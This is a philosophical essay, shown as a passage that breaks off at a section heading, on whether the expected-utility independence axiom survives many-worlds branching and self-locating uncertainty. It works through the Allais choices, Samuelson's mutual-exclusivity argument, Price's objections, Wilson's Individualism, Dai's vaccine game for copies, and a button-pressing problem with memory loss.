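# The Independence Axiom When the World Branches: Indexical Uncertainty, Unusable Utility and Trade Between Branches

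## The axiom, the branches and the question

The independence axiom is a condition on rational preference in expected-utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent who satisfies it compares two gambles only by the parts in which they differ. If both gambles pay the same prize when a coin lands tails, the size of that prize doesn't affect which gamble the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers have argued over the axiom since the 1950s, mostly about how people ought to treat risk.

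A separate difficulty is that the usual reason for ignoring the tails prize, that nobody receives it if the coin lands heads, does not always apply. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some "coins" land both ways, each in its own branch of the universe, so somebody gets each prize. The same is true when an agent has an exact copy and knows everything about the world except which of the two it is. Whether the axiom still holds in these cases, and what an agent should do if it fails, are questions for both decision theory and the philosophy of physics.

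### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. One lottery might give a 50% chance of winning $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Outcomes need not be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that most current writers include in an outcome every fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent, so a full description covers the entire world in which the agent ends up. This is awkward when a world contains many branches.

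A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Each outcome enters this sum on its own, as its utility times its probability. An expected-utility maximiser prefers whichever lottery has the larger sum.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this procedure from conditions on preference alone. Write A ≽ B for "the agent likes A at least as much as B", and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. In a common modern version the four axioms are:

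- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences meet all four has a utility function such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. It comes from the agent's choices between lotteries, and its curvature reflects the agent's attitude to risk. For that reason *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay critical of the axiom, warns against reading the theorem as proof that a rational agent averages how good each outcome feels.

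Independence is the condition that makes preference linear in the probabilities. Suppose an agent facing the three-prize lottery above is indifferent between $200 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of $300 and a 40% chance of $100. (Continuity guarantees that some such percentage exists.) By independence, the agent can swap the $200 prize in the lottery for that gamble without making the lottery better or worse, since everything else stays the same. Only two prizes then remain, and the total chance of $300 is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42. If u($100) = 0, u($200) = 0.6 and u($300) = 1, the expected utility of the original lottery is also 0.42.

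The same substitution reduces any lottery over these prizes to a chance of the best one, and that chance equals the sum of pᵢu(xᵢ). This sum is linear in the probabilities, so shifting one percentage point of probability from $100 to $300 is worth the same to the agent whatever else the lottery contains.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people's preferences are not linear in this way. The first choice is between one million dollars for sure and a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, each paying nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second.

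A draw from a hundred numbered tickets reproduces all four lotteries and makes the common part visible.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, 10% chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

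In each choice, the two lotteries pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Allais's two choices differ only in that those 89 tickets pay a million in the first and nothing in the second. Let A be a million for certain, B a lottery with ten chances in eleven of five million and one in eleven of nothing, and C the prize on those 89 tickets. Both choices then have the form "A with probability 0.11, otherwise C" against "B with probability 0.11, otherwise C". Under independence, a person who prefers A to B must take the safer side both times, and a person who prefers B to A must take the riskier side both times.

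No assignment of utilities is consistent with the common pattern. Preferring the sure million implies that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), once the shared 0.89u($1m) is subtracted from both sides. Preferring the 10% chance of five million implies the opposite inequality.

The fact that many people choose this way does not show that they should. *On The Independence Axiom* defends them on the grounds that a person faces the whole distribution of results, and the 89 tickets provide certainty in one choice and nothing in the other. Other writers keep the axiom and redescribe the outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that someone who gives up a near-certain thousand pounds and wins nothing ends up with "£0 and considerable frustration", which is worse than plain £0. But if any felt difference makes an outcome different, the axiom rules out hardly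 any pattern of choice.

Both sides of this dispute take for granted that somebody draws one ticket and that the prizes on the other ninety-nine go to no one.

### Possible worlds, branches and copies

A possible world is a complete way things could be, and ordinarily only one is actual. Before the draw there are a hundred possibilities, one per ticket, and afterwards ninety-nine of them are only ways things might have gone. The probabilities express how confident the agent is, before the draw, that each possibility is the actual one.

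All branches of a many-worlds universe are actual. In the interpretation the physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957, the basic equation of quantum mechanics applies to everything, including observers, and no process selects one result of a measurement. When an observer measures a particle that can show "up" or "down", the universe divides into a branch with an observer who sees "up" and a branch with an observer who sees "down". Each result leaves its own traces in a vast number of surrounding particles, so the branches stop affecting each other for practical purposes, and neither observer feels the split. Every branch has an amplitude, a number given by quantum theory, and the squared size of the amplitude is the branch's Born weight. The weights add up to one. If "up" has weight 0.8, physicists ordinarily read this as an 80% chance of seeing "up", and the frequencies they observe in experiments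 fit that reading. The weight does not measure the number of branches. Mandolesi (2018) explains in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that the philosopher David Wallace argues there is no good way to count branches, because branching happens in all kinds of interactions and the number depends on how finely one divides them.

Everett's defenders agree that branches have weights. According to Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, they disagree about whether the weights are chances or only a measure of how much a rational agent should care about each branch. An observer who knows the full quantum state before the measurement knows that both results will occur, so it is hard to see what she could be uncertain about. One of Saunders's answers is that she can close her eyes. After the device has registered a result but before she looks, there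 are two observers, and neither knows which one she is.

Her ignorance at that moment is indexical, or self-locating, uncertainty: uncertainty about who, where or when one is in the world, rather than about what the world is like. It does not require quantum mechanics. Someone who wakes as one of two exact copies in identical rooms can have a perfect description of the building and still not know which room this is. A person who wakes on two successive days with no memory of the earlier waking cannot tell which day it is. Copies and moments within a single course of events can affect one another, whereas branches cannot, and this difference matters for the axiom. Two copies can meet or trade, or one can press a button that changes what the other finds, and a person on Monday can spend the money that the same person would have found on Tuesday.

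### Local and global outcomes

A local outcome is what happens at one branch or location, and a global outcome is what happens across all of them. The distinction hardly comes up when there is a single actual world with a single agent in it, because each outcome in a lottery already covers everything that happens.

When the world branches, one has to choose whether an outcome is what happens on one branch or what happens across all of them. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, describes how the physicist David Deutsch adapted decision theory to Everett's picture. Deutsch replaced possible states of the world with branches and took outcomes to be local, meaning what happens to individual copies of the agent on particular branches. Price objects that a branching universe gives agents something new to have preferences about, namely the whole, and that rationality does not require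 them to build their view of the whole out of separate views of its parts.

The assumption in dispute is separability across branches: the ranking of local outcomes in one branch does not depend on what happens in the others. For two branches, write (x, y) for the global outcome with x in the left branch and y in the right. The agent's preferences are separable when, for all x, x′, y and y′,

(x, y) ≽ (x′, y) exactly when (x, y′) ≽ (x′, y′),

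and likewise with the branches exchanged.

This closely resembles independence, and Leonard Savage's version of the axiom helps explain why. In 1954 Savage, a statistician, described gambles as assignments of outcomes to states of the world, without probabilities given in advance. Under the sure-thing principle, his counterpart of independence, if two acts have the same results whenever an event E does not occur, then only their results when E occurs should decide between them. Replacing E with "the branches in which the particle shows up" turns the sure-thing principle into separability across branches.

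Independence over lotteries of global outcomes is a different condition from separability across branches. Suppose a composer is about to split into two branches and cares only about how many different works will exist across both. The utility is 1 if both successors write a symphony or both write an opera, and 2 if one writes a symphony and the other an opera. Which work the composer wants from one successor depends on what the other writes, so separability fails.

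We can now add ordinary uncertainty with a coin toss that has only one actual outcome. Heads leads to one symphony and one opera, tails to two symphonies. The composer values this lottery at ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 and ranks all other lotteries over global outcomes by expected utility as well. All four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold, including independence, because each outcome in a lottery fully describes both branches.

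Conversely, someone might value a global outcome by adding up the values of its branches, which satisfies separability, and still violate independence by making Allais's choices when a draw of tickets decides which global outcome occurs. So an argument for independence among global outcomes does not by itself support separability, and a counterexample to separability does not by itself refute independence.

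Redescribing the composer's local outcomes does not close the gap either. "A symphony, with an opera in the other branch" and "a symphony, with a symphony in the other branch" could each be given a fixed utility, but these descriptions cover both branches, so the outcomes they describe are global.

### The question in 2009

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asked whether expected-utility theory applies to indexical uncertainty. Dai had searched the web for the two terms together, found nothing, and wondered whether the point was new or mistaken. Dai accepted independence where p is a probability about the state of the world, because what happens in other possible worlds should not affect a preference about this one: "Why should it, if only one possible world is actual?"

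Dai saw no way to interpret pA + (1 − p)C when p is the probability of being at one location rather than another. If A and C are local outcomes, what happens at one location can depend physically on a choice made at the other, in which case "the consequence of choosing here" has no definite meaning. What the agent wants at one location can also depend on what happens at the other, in which case the local outcome has no definite utility. Dai's example of this second problem is a game in which two copies of an agent want at least one of them to get a working vaccine. If A and C are global outcomes, the expression combines two different complete histories of the same world, which Dai called nonsensical.

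In the terms above, this challenges separability but leaves independence over global outcomes intact. An agent can still rank those outcomes, as the composer does. But as Dai pointed out for the vaccine game, once each choice has a single global outcome, the probability of being at a particular location plays no part in the decision. A later comment under the post illustrates the same loss by counting. Two players with three options each have nine joint decisions, and an agent who lists all nine can value them in any way. An agent who lists each player's three options separately has only six items to value and cannot express a preference that depends on the combination.

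In the first reply to Dai, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends beyond indexical uncertainty to uncertainty of every kind, because possible worlds can trade with each other. He later gave the example of two agents in alternative worlds who each produce what the other values. He views independence as an approximation that breaks down as agents become able to study counterfactuals, the ways things might have gone. Physics can carry information between two locations in one world, but carrying it between possible worlds takes a mind that can work out what the agent in the other world would do.

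If Nesov is right, the axiom can fail even where only one world is actual, the one case in which Dai had not questioned it. Another participant in the discussion rejected the idea outright, arguing that an agent whose possible futures seem to interact has represented them wrongly. The critic added that anyone who finds fault with the standard model should give an example that another model handles better.

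## The argument that only one outcome will be real

Expected-utility theory values each prize in a lottery separately and then adds up the values. Doing the same for baskets of goods would give the wrong value for most of them, because the worth of one item often depends on the others. A left shoe is worth very little without a right one, so economists call the two complements. An apple is worth less to someone who has a full bowl of pears, so economists call apples and pears substitutes. It is rational for a shopper to take these effects into account. The classical defence of the independence axiom is that lotteries differ from baskets, because a shopper takes home everything in the basket but the holder of a lottery ticket gets only one of the prizes.

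### Prizes that exclude each other

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave this defence before anyone had stated the axiom explicitly. They remarked that the alternatives in a gamble exclude each other, so that "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied probabilities to classes of equally good lotteries rather than to single lotteries. That makes sense only if replacing a lottery inside a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble's value unchanged, which is a version of independence.

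The economist Paul Samuelson made the point famous. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) recounts that he began as a severe critic of expected utility. In 1950 Savage sent him a betting argument of the kind in which a person who violates the axiom accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. According to Fishburn and Wakker, this persuaded Samuelson, but that summer he found a reason he thought more convincing. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, Samuelson (1952) attributed his change of mind to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

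Suppose an agent will receive A or B, whichever she chose in advance, if a coin lands heads, and C if it lands tails. She will never have C together with A or B, so C cannot make either of them more or less useful to her. If she prefers A to B, the possibility of getting C gives her no reason to change that preference.

*The Early Debates*, on the HET Website, illustrates how easy this argument is to misapply. One travel agency gives its customers a ticket to Paris and another gives a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both agencies then change their offers to an 80% chance of the usual ticket and a 20% chance of a book of vouchers for London theatres. The change is no reason to switch to the London agency, even though the vouchers go well with a trip to London, because customers get them instead of the ticket. If a customer received both, they would form a single outcome, "London with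 theatre vouchers", which the axiom would let her value however she likes.

Fishburn and Wakker point out that Savage's sure-thing principle is formally identical to a condition economists had already studied for baskets of goods. That condition often fails for baskets, where the shopper receives every item. The case for applying it to gambles depends on the agent receiving only one of the possible outcomes.

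### What branching changes

Now suppose that the travel agencies use a quantum measurement for their draw and that the many-worlds interpretation is true. A customer of the London agency will have one successor with a ticket, in a branch of weight 0.8, and another with a book of vouchers, in a branch of weight 0.2, so both outcomes will be real.

Branching puts the prizes in separate branches that do not interact, so nobody can take the vouchers to London. In an ordinary lottery, "mutually exclusive" means both that nobody enjoys two prizes at once and that only one prize ever exists. Only the first is true when the world branches, because all the prizes exist.

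A customer who cares only about how each successor's holiday goes has no more reason than an ordinary gambler to value the two prizes as a pair. The branches are separate, so the vouchers do nothing for the successor in London.

This does not settle the case of the composer in the previous section, who wants one symphony and one opera to exist, because that wish does not depend on using the two works together. In a one-world lottery the wish would be strange, because only one work will ever exist, so there is no actual pair of works that could be varied. Dai accepted independence between possible worlds for the same reason. When both successors are real, both works exist, and the composer can want them to differ.

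A critic could say that one-world agents also have something extra to care about, namely the probabilities themselves. Price gives two reasons for thinking the cases are different. First, a physicist who accepts many worlds cannot treat the extra branches as optional, because they are central to the theory. Second, the branches contain more of what people already care about, such as other people's pleasures and pains, whereas only metaphysicians would care about probabilities as such.

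### The victim who does not exist

The premise that only one outcome is real also explains why people give little thought to unlikely harms. Price imagines that a shark at Bondi Beach has bitten off his right leg and that surgeons offer to replace it with a reversed copy of his left leg. There is a small risk that he will lose his left leg too, or die under the anaesthetic. He consents, and wakes with two good legs. He does not care about a man left with no legs by the operation, because no such man exists, and he cared little beforehand because he was very confident that no such man ever would.

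Price calls this the Credence-Existence Link. We give absolute preference to actual people over merely possible ones, and probabilities express how confident we are about which people will be actual. He then changes the story so that the clinic copies his whole body, removes the good right leg from the copy and attaches it to him, and a legless twin wakes in another ward. Price finds this much harder to accept. Learning that the other ward is in a different branch of very low weight would not reassure him, because the twin is really suffering however low the weight.

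The example is flawed because some of the discomfort surely comes from the surgeons taking the twin's leg, and non-interacting branches cannot supply each other with legs. A fairer example would be an ordinary operation whose success depends on a quantum event, leaving the patient healthy in branches with nearly all the weight and legless in the rest. If many-worlds is true, people already consent to operations like that, and few would think they had done something terrible on learning of the other branch. But the philosophical point doesn't depend on how strongly people react. The patient can no longer say that the victim will not exist, so he needs some other reason for giving him so little thought.

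Price uses the fact that only one outcome will be real to explain why an improbable outcome should count for less, while Samuelson uses it to explain why the value of one outcome should not depend on another. An agent could care about each branch in proportion to its Born weight, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls a caring measure, and still want an opera in one branch only if there is a symphony in the other. So a justification for weighting branches would not automatically justify treating them as separable.

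### What remains of the case for the axiom

Even if this argument fails for branches, the axiom could still be true, and the argument still works for global outcomes. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two complete universes she inhabits, each with its own collection of branches. Only one of the universes is actual, so she can reason about them just as Samuelson reasoned about heads and tails.

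The axiom needs a different justification across branches, and one candidate comes from Savage's letters. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short note drawing on Moscati's history, quotes the sentence it credits with finally persuading Samuelson. Savage wrote that any sane person prefers one action to another if the first never has a worse result and has a better one in some possible event. His claim does not mention outcomes excluding each other.

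*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* starts from a similar thought. A coin toss will send you to Freedonia or Sylvania. If someone adds travel money to the Freedonia trip and leaves the Sylvania trip unchanged, the whole prospect improves, because a better outcome replaces a worse one at the same probability.

Both arguments compare results one event at a time, so they require an agent who can tell which result is better in one event without knowing what happens in the others. The composer cannot do this across branches. An agent who cares about equality between branches may also object to making only one successor better off. The arguments therefore work well for people whose values are already separable, but those people did not need convincing. Another defence, based on how agents choose in a sequence of steps, depends on whether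 they keep to their earlier plans.

Even in a single world, the fact that only one outcome will be real never proved the independence axiom. It concerns what exists after the draw, but the agent chooses before the draw, when every prize is still possible. Defenders of the Allais choices think she may reasonably care about the whole spread of prizes. Decision theorists have disagreed about this for decades. According to an *Editors Note* to one exchange, Edward McClennen gave up independence and kept the requirement that preferences form an ordering, while Teddy Seidenfeld did the reverse. Peter Hammond, the third participant, argued against weakening the standard theory at all.

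If only one outcome will be real, anyone who cares about the spread of prizes has to explain why prizes that nobody receives should matter. In a many-worlds universe somebody does receive them, so the defender of separability has to explain their position instead.

### Uncertainty before the split

One way to restore the premise is to say that, from the agent's perspective, only one outcome will happen. Simon Saunders and David Wallace have defended versions of this view, usually called subjective uncertainty. They argue that an agent who is about to branch should be in the same state of mind as someone in a one-world universe who knows that one of several futures will happen but not which. Wallace accepts that someone looking at the whole universe from outside would not see this uncertainty, because it depends on having a location within the universe.

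Price makes an objection that would apply even if an agent who knows the full quantum state did have something to be uncertain about. He imagines a benefactor choosing between options that affect a group of children. The benefactor knows exactly how happy each option would make each child, and he wants to maximize their total happiness. He expects to die before his choice affects them, but then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of the children.

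Price asks whether the benefactor, on learning that he will be reborn as one of the children, needs a probability of being each child. If he will still care about the whole group after he is reborn, the news makes no difference, because his future self will want what he wants now. It also makes no difference if he will take on the selfish concerns of whichever child he becomes, since he already knew that a child with those concerns would exist. The news matters only if it changes what he cares about today, so that he stops adding up the children's happiness and starts weighting each child's happiness by his confidence that he will be that child. Price grants that somebody could react like this, but says it would be absurd to claim that rationality requires it.

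If only one of the children will live and the benefactor doesn't know which, he does need probabilities, whether or not he will be the survivor. His uncertainty comes from the fact that the world will contain only one of the children he cares about. In many-worlds, by contrast, all of them are real.

Wallace's partial answer, which Price quotes, is that it can be just as uncertain whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow as whether I will see "up", so the uncertainty need not be about the agent's own experiences. This helps with agents who expect to die before the outcome, but not with the benefactor, who already cares about the people in every branch and so has no use for a probability that picks out one of them.

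The benefactor case shows that subjective uncertainty cannot restore the defence for every agent. An agent who cares only about her own future could still say "only one of these lives will be mine" and argue as Samuelson did. But the axiom was meant to hold whatever the agent cares about, including a dying parent's hopes for a child, so a defence that works only for self-interested agents is much narrower than the original.

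### Each branch as a possible world

Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, tries to restore the premise in full by changing what counts as a possible world. Most philosophers who write about many-worlds treat the whole branching universe as one possible world, a view he calls Collectivism. He proposes Individualism, on which each branch is a separate possible world.

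Wilson suspects that people favour Collectivism because they assume that each model of a physical theory represents exactly one possible world. He thinks this assumption is harmless in classical mechanics but unjustified in a theory about many worlds. He draws a comparison with the philosopher David Lewis's view that all possible worlds exist as fully as ours does. If a physical theory described all of Lewis's worlds, the assumption would imply that together they were a single possible world, which would rule out Lewis's view before anyone had examined it. Wilson does not claim the comparison is conclusive.

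Wilson combines Individualism with two further ideas. The first is that branches are separate from the start, rather than sharing an early history and then splitting. Their early histories are exactly alike, but each person lives in only one branch. The second, borrowed from Lewis, is that "actual" works like "here", so for each person the actual branch is the one she lives in. An agent before a measurement is then uncertain in the ordinary way. She lives in one of many worlds that have matched so far, and she doesn't know whether the device will show "up" in hers. The possibilities exclude each other and only one of them is actual, so the original reason for independence applies again.

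In the old argument, the patient at Bondi could ignore the man with no legs because there was no such man. But on Wilson's view the man exists and is in pain, in a world that the patient calls non-actual because the patient himself doesn't live there. Someone's suffering doesn't normally count for less because they are somewhere else. The patient's choice also affects that man. The worlds match until the measurement, so each contains a counterpart of the patient who signs the same consent form for the same reasons. As Price observes, a rule for choosing between quantum gambles is a rule for choosing between future states of the whole wave function. In Lewis's theory, by contrast, nobody's choice changes what the total collection of worlds contains.

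It is also unclear why anyone should adopt Individualism. Wilson says that the physics does not settle the matter and that we should judge each view by its overall usefulness. Much of the usefulness he claims for Individualism is that it makes sense of probability in a many-worlds universe. That is a respectable reason for a metaphysician to adopt it, but it is less helpful to someone who doubts that branches behave like the outcomes of a lottery, because she would have to accept that they do in order to see the benefit.

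### Uncertainty after the split

The observer who keeps her eyes closed after a measurement doesn't know which branch she is in, and this self-locating uncertainty requires no new account of possible worlds. The philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll take it as the source of probability in many-worlds. They have to deal with Adam Elga's principle of indifference, under which an observer should be equally confident in each location that fits her evidence. If the principle is applied simply to two branches, each observer should be 50% confident that she is in the "up" branch, even if that branch has a Born weight of 0.8. Sebens and Carroll argue that the reasoning behind the principle, properly applied to quantum mechanics, leads to the Born weights instead.

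*Against Self-Location* (2024) criticizes them and separates two kinds of ignorance that look alike, superficial and pure. Suppose you wake without an alarm and haven't yet seen a clock. Your uncertainty about the time is superficial, because in each possible world you wake at exactly one time that morning, so the times you are considering belong to different possible worlds. In a pure case, all the locations you are considering belong to the same world. The paper argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign probabilities in pure cases, because the analogies people use to justify particular numbers fail.

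On the usual view of possible worlds, the observer with her eyes closed is in a pure case of indexical uncertainty, because she may know the whole quantum state and both branches belong to it. If the paper is right, reason then doesn't require her to accept any particular value of p in pA + (1 − p)C. On Wilson's view, each branch is a separate possible world, so her uncertainty is only superficially indexical, like that of someone without a clock. Whether Sebens and Carroll have found a reliable source of probability may therefore depend on a metaphysical choice that Wilson says physics leaves open.

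Even if we grant the probabilities, the observer is uncertain about which observer she is, not about which outcome happens. An ordinary gambler who sees heads learns that tails did not happen. When the observer opens her eyes and sees "up", she learns which observer she is, and the observer who sees "down" exists just as much as before. This uncertainty also arises only after the measurement, whereas people usually accept or refuse a gamble before it. If the observer waits and decides with her eyes closed, her counterpart in the other branch has the same information and habits of thought and will presumably decide the same way, so the decision still has results in both branches.

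### Describing outcomes more fully

Perhaps defenders of the axiom don't need the premise, since they can always redescribe the outcomes, as some do with the Allais choices.

HET Website has a good example of an apparent violation. Suppose the travel agencies replace the theatre vouchers with a free showing of a film set in Paris. A customer of the Paris agency who ends up with the film may spend two hours regretting the trip she missed, while a customer of the London agency just watches a film. Someone who would rather go to Paris might therefore choose the London agency, which the axiom forbids. The defender answers that "a film" and "a film after missing a trip to Paris" are different outcomes. Once the descriptions include the disappointment, the two offers no longer have a prize in common, so the choice does not violate the axiom.

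A preference for fairness can be reconciled with independence in the same way. A parent with one sweet and two children may be indifferent about which child gets it and still prefer tossing a coin to choosing. Independence implies that the toss is no better than giving the sweet to either child. But "she got it by a fair toss" and "she got it because I picked her" can count as different outcomes, in which case the parent's preference does not violate independence.

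As with the Allais choices, no set of choices could violate the axiom if unlimited redescription were allowed, since any two choices differ in some way, if only because the agent remembers having faced a different one.

Describing the outcomes more fully protects the axiom, but it also undermines the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. To derive a utility function, the theorem needs the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes. One of these lotteries gives a 100% chance of "a film after missing a trip to Paris" and no chance of a trip to Paris. Such a lottery could not exist, and it's hard to say what preferring it would mean.

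John Broome proposes limiting redescription by treating two outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This gives the axiom some content again, but that content depends on a judgement about which preferences are rational. In a one-world lottery the judgement is often easy, since it seems odd to mind what would have happened if nobody feels any different and nobody was treated unfairly. Many-worlds makes it harder, because other branches are real and decision theory, as Price understands it, lets agents care about anything real. If it is reasonable to care about the people in other branches, then Broome's test allows an outcome in one branch to differ according to what happens in another. The axiom cannot be used to settle whether such concern is reasonable, because one has to answer that question before knowing what the outcomes are.

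Feelings are easier to include in a local outcome than other kinds of value. If a successor watches the film in a bad temper because she knows that another successor is in Paris, the bad temper is in her branch, and the agent can include it in the local outcome without mentioning Paris. But the composer wants one successor to write a symphony and the other an opera, and this can happen without either knowing or minding what the other is writing, so there is no local fact to add to the description.

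## Copies who must choose without knowing which copy they are

Unlike the composer, who chooses before the split and can plan for both successors, copies who wake in identical rooms have to choose after it. Neither knows which copy it is, and each can expect the other to reason exactly as it does. Dai's vaccine game shows how this affects the independence axiom.

### The vaccine game

Someone copies you in your sleep. You and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. The first injects you with vaccine A, the second with vaccine B, and the third with A if you are the original and B if you are the clone. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Dai gives no odds, so suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. Because the rooms are identical, you will both press the same button.

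| Button both copies press | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that someone gets a working vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | A | A | 1/2 |
| Vaccine B | B | B | 1/2 |
| Third button | A | B | 1 |

The third button is clearly best, but we run into trouble when we try to derive that answer by treating "am I the original?" like any other unknown fact. Let p be the probability that you are the original, A the local outcome "I get vaccine A", and B the local outcome "I get vaccine B". The third button then offers pA + (1 − p)B. Of the other two, one offers A for certain and the other offers B for certain.

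Independence has to hold whatever the shared prize C is. In the discussion under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai puts A in place of C, and then B. Each substitution gives a comparison that has to agree with your ranking of A and B, so the two comparisons have to agree with each other:

pA + (1 − p)A ≽ pB + (1 − p)A exactly when pA + (1 − p)B ≽ pB + (1 − p)B.

The left side is the claim that "both copies get vaccine A" is at least as good as "the original gets B and the clone gets A". That is false, because giving out one of each guarantees that somebody gets a working vaccine. The right side is the claim that "the original gets A and the clone gets B" is at least as good as "both get B", which is true for the same reason, so the equivalence fails.

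This derivation doesn't assume that you prefer A to B, since the two comparisons have to agree whichever way you rank them. A commenter thought it did, and objected that Dai had already called such a preference meaningless. The commenter was right that you have no such ranking, because you would rather have whichever one your counterpart isn't getting.

We could still assign utilities to the local outcomes. Your own vaccine has a 1/2 chance of working whichever it is, so A and B would each have utility 1/2. The third button would then be worth p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2, the same as the other two, so the calculation leaves out what makes the third button better.

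Assigning utilities to global outcomes gives the right answer. "One of each" has utility 1, and the other two outcomes have utility 1/2. But the value of pressing the third button doesn't depend on your probability p of being the original. The button leads to "one of each" whether you are the original or the clone, so its value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1.

### Is it just a different state, or just game theory?

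One critic in the discussion thought the solution was easy, because being at a different location is a different state of the world and you can compute the utility in each state separately, as usual. Dai replied that one world can contain both copies, and you can be either of them. The critic answered that only one of the two is "you", and that you should treat both as you would treat any other agents.

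You can legitimately include your location in the description of a state. Philosophers call the result a centred world, meaning a possible world with a marked position in it. The problem arises when you assign utilities. To work out the utility of pressing the vaccine A button in the state "I am the original", you need to know what the clone receives. That depends on what the clone presses, which will be whatever you press. Once you account for this, each button has the same utility in both states, so the probability of being the original again makes no difference to the choice.

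Another commenter restated the puzzle without any copying. Two test subjects sit in separate rooms, and neither knows which room they are in. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and each wins $100 if the buttons they press stand for different numbers. Both should obviously press the third button, and the commenter asked what was supposed to be interesting about that.

Dai agreed that the puzzle disappears in this version, because game theory accounts for how the players' choices combine. But the usual way to handle indexical uncertainty is to assign a probability to each location and maximise expected utility, and the game-theoretic solution never uses the probability of being in room 1. If the correct method doesn't need these probabilities, it isn't clear what they mean or what people disagree about when they argue over them.

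Ordinary game theory doesn't quite fit the copies either. Without the third button, two ordinary players who could talk beforehand would agree to take different vaccines. Two exact copies cannot carry out such an agreement, because neither can know which part to play. Their best option is for each to toss a coin. They then take different vaccines half the time, which raises the chance that someone gets a working one from 1/2 to 3/4. So the copies are players who must all follow the same rule, although the rule may include a coin toss.

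Many years later, replying to a reader, Dai suggested that the vaccine game is more of an argument against causal decision theory, under which an agent counts only what its own act causes. Your press doesn't cause your counterpart's press, so the third button brings about "a 50% chance that I get A and a 50% chance that I get B", and strictly preferring that to both A and B violates independence. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own act as evidence about what an exact copy will do. On that theory, each button leads to a result for both copies, and there is no violation. The reader wasn't sure that causal decision theory has this problem, since a causal reasoner can still think it likely that the other copy will press the third button. Dai found the point confusing too.

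Whichever theory is right, "I get vaccine A" still has no utility of its own. Dai also thought the original post's other argument, about locations that physically affect each other, probably still worked.

### A prize that one press can use up

A commenter on the post gave an example of physical interaction. A room has two buttons, X and Y. Each press of X pays $100 with probability p. A press of Y pays $150 with probability p, but only if Y has not already paid out. You enter the room, press a button, lose all memory of the visit, then enter again and press a button a second time. You cannot tell which visit you are on, so without a coin to toss you will press the same button both times.

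Pressing X twice earns 2p × $100 on average. Pressing Y twice earns $150 unless both presses fail, which has probability (1 − p)², so the average is (2p − p²) × $150. In dollars, the advantage of Y over X is

150(2p − p²) − 200p = 50p(2 − 3p).

Y earns more than X when p is below 2/3 and less when p is above it. At p = 0.5, Y earns $112.50 and X earns $100. At p = 0.8, Y earns $144 and X earns $160.

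This is consistent with the axiom, because Y pays $150 with a probability lower than p. If both buttons paid with probability p, independence would require you to prefer Y for every p, since you prefer $150 to $100. But if your habit is to press Y, there is a 1/2 chance that this is your second visit, and in that case a chance p that the prize has already gone. The prize is still there with probability 1 − p/2, so a press of Y pays with probability p(1 − p/2). At p = 0.8, Y gives a 48% chance of $150 and X gives an 80% chance of $100, and independence does not require you to prefer Y.

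Once the lotteries are described correctly, assigning a 1/2 chance to being on each visit gives the right answer. Each press of Y is worth 0.48 × $150 = $72, and two presses are worth $144, which matches the direct calculation. Adding up by location works here because the total payoff is the sum of the money from the two visits. But calculating the 48% requires assuming what you do on the other visit, so a single press of Y has no fixed lottery until you have settled on a plan for both.

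The amnesia isn't essential, because a second person could replace your later self as long as neither of you knows who goes first. If you can agree on a plan beforehand, one of you can press X and the other Y. This earns $250p on average, and it beats pressing Y twice whenever p is above 1/3.

The forgetful player can get part of this benefit by randomizing. At p = 0.5, pressing Y with probability 2/3 on each visit earns about $116.67 on average, more than pressing either button both times. This looks like another violation of independence, under which a mixture of two options is never better than both of them. Randomizing also beats both fixed choices in the best-known problem of this kind.

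### The absent-minded driver

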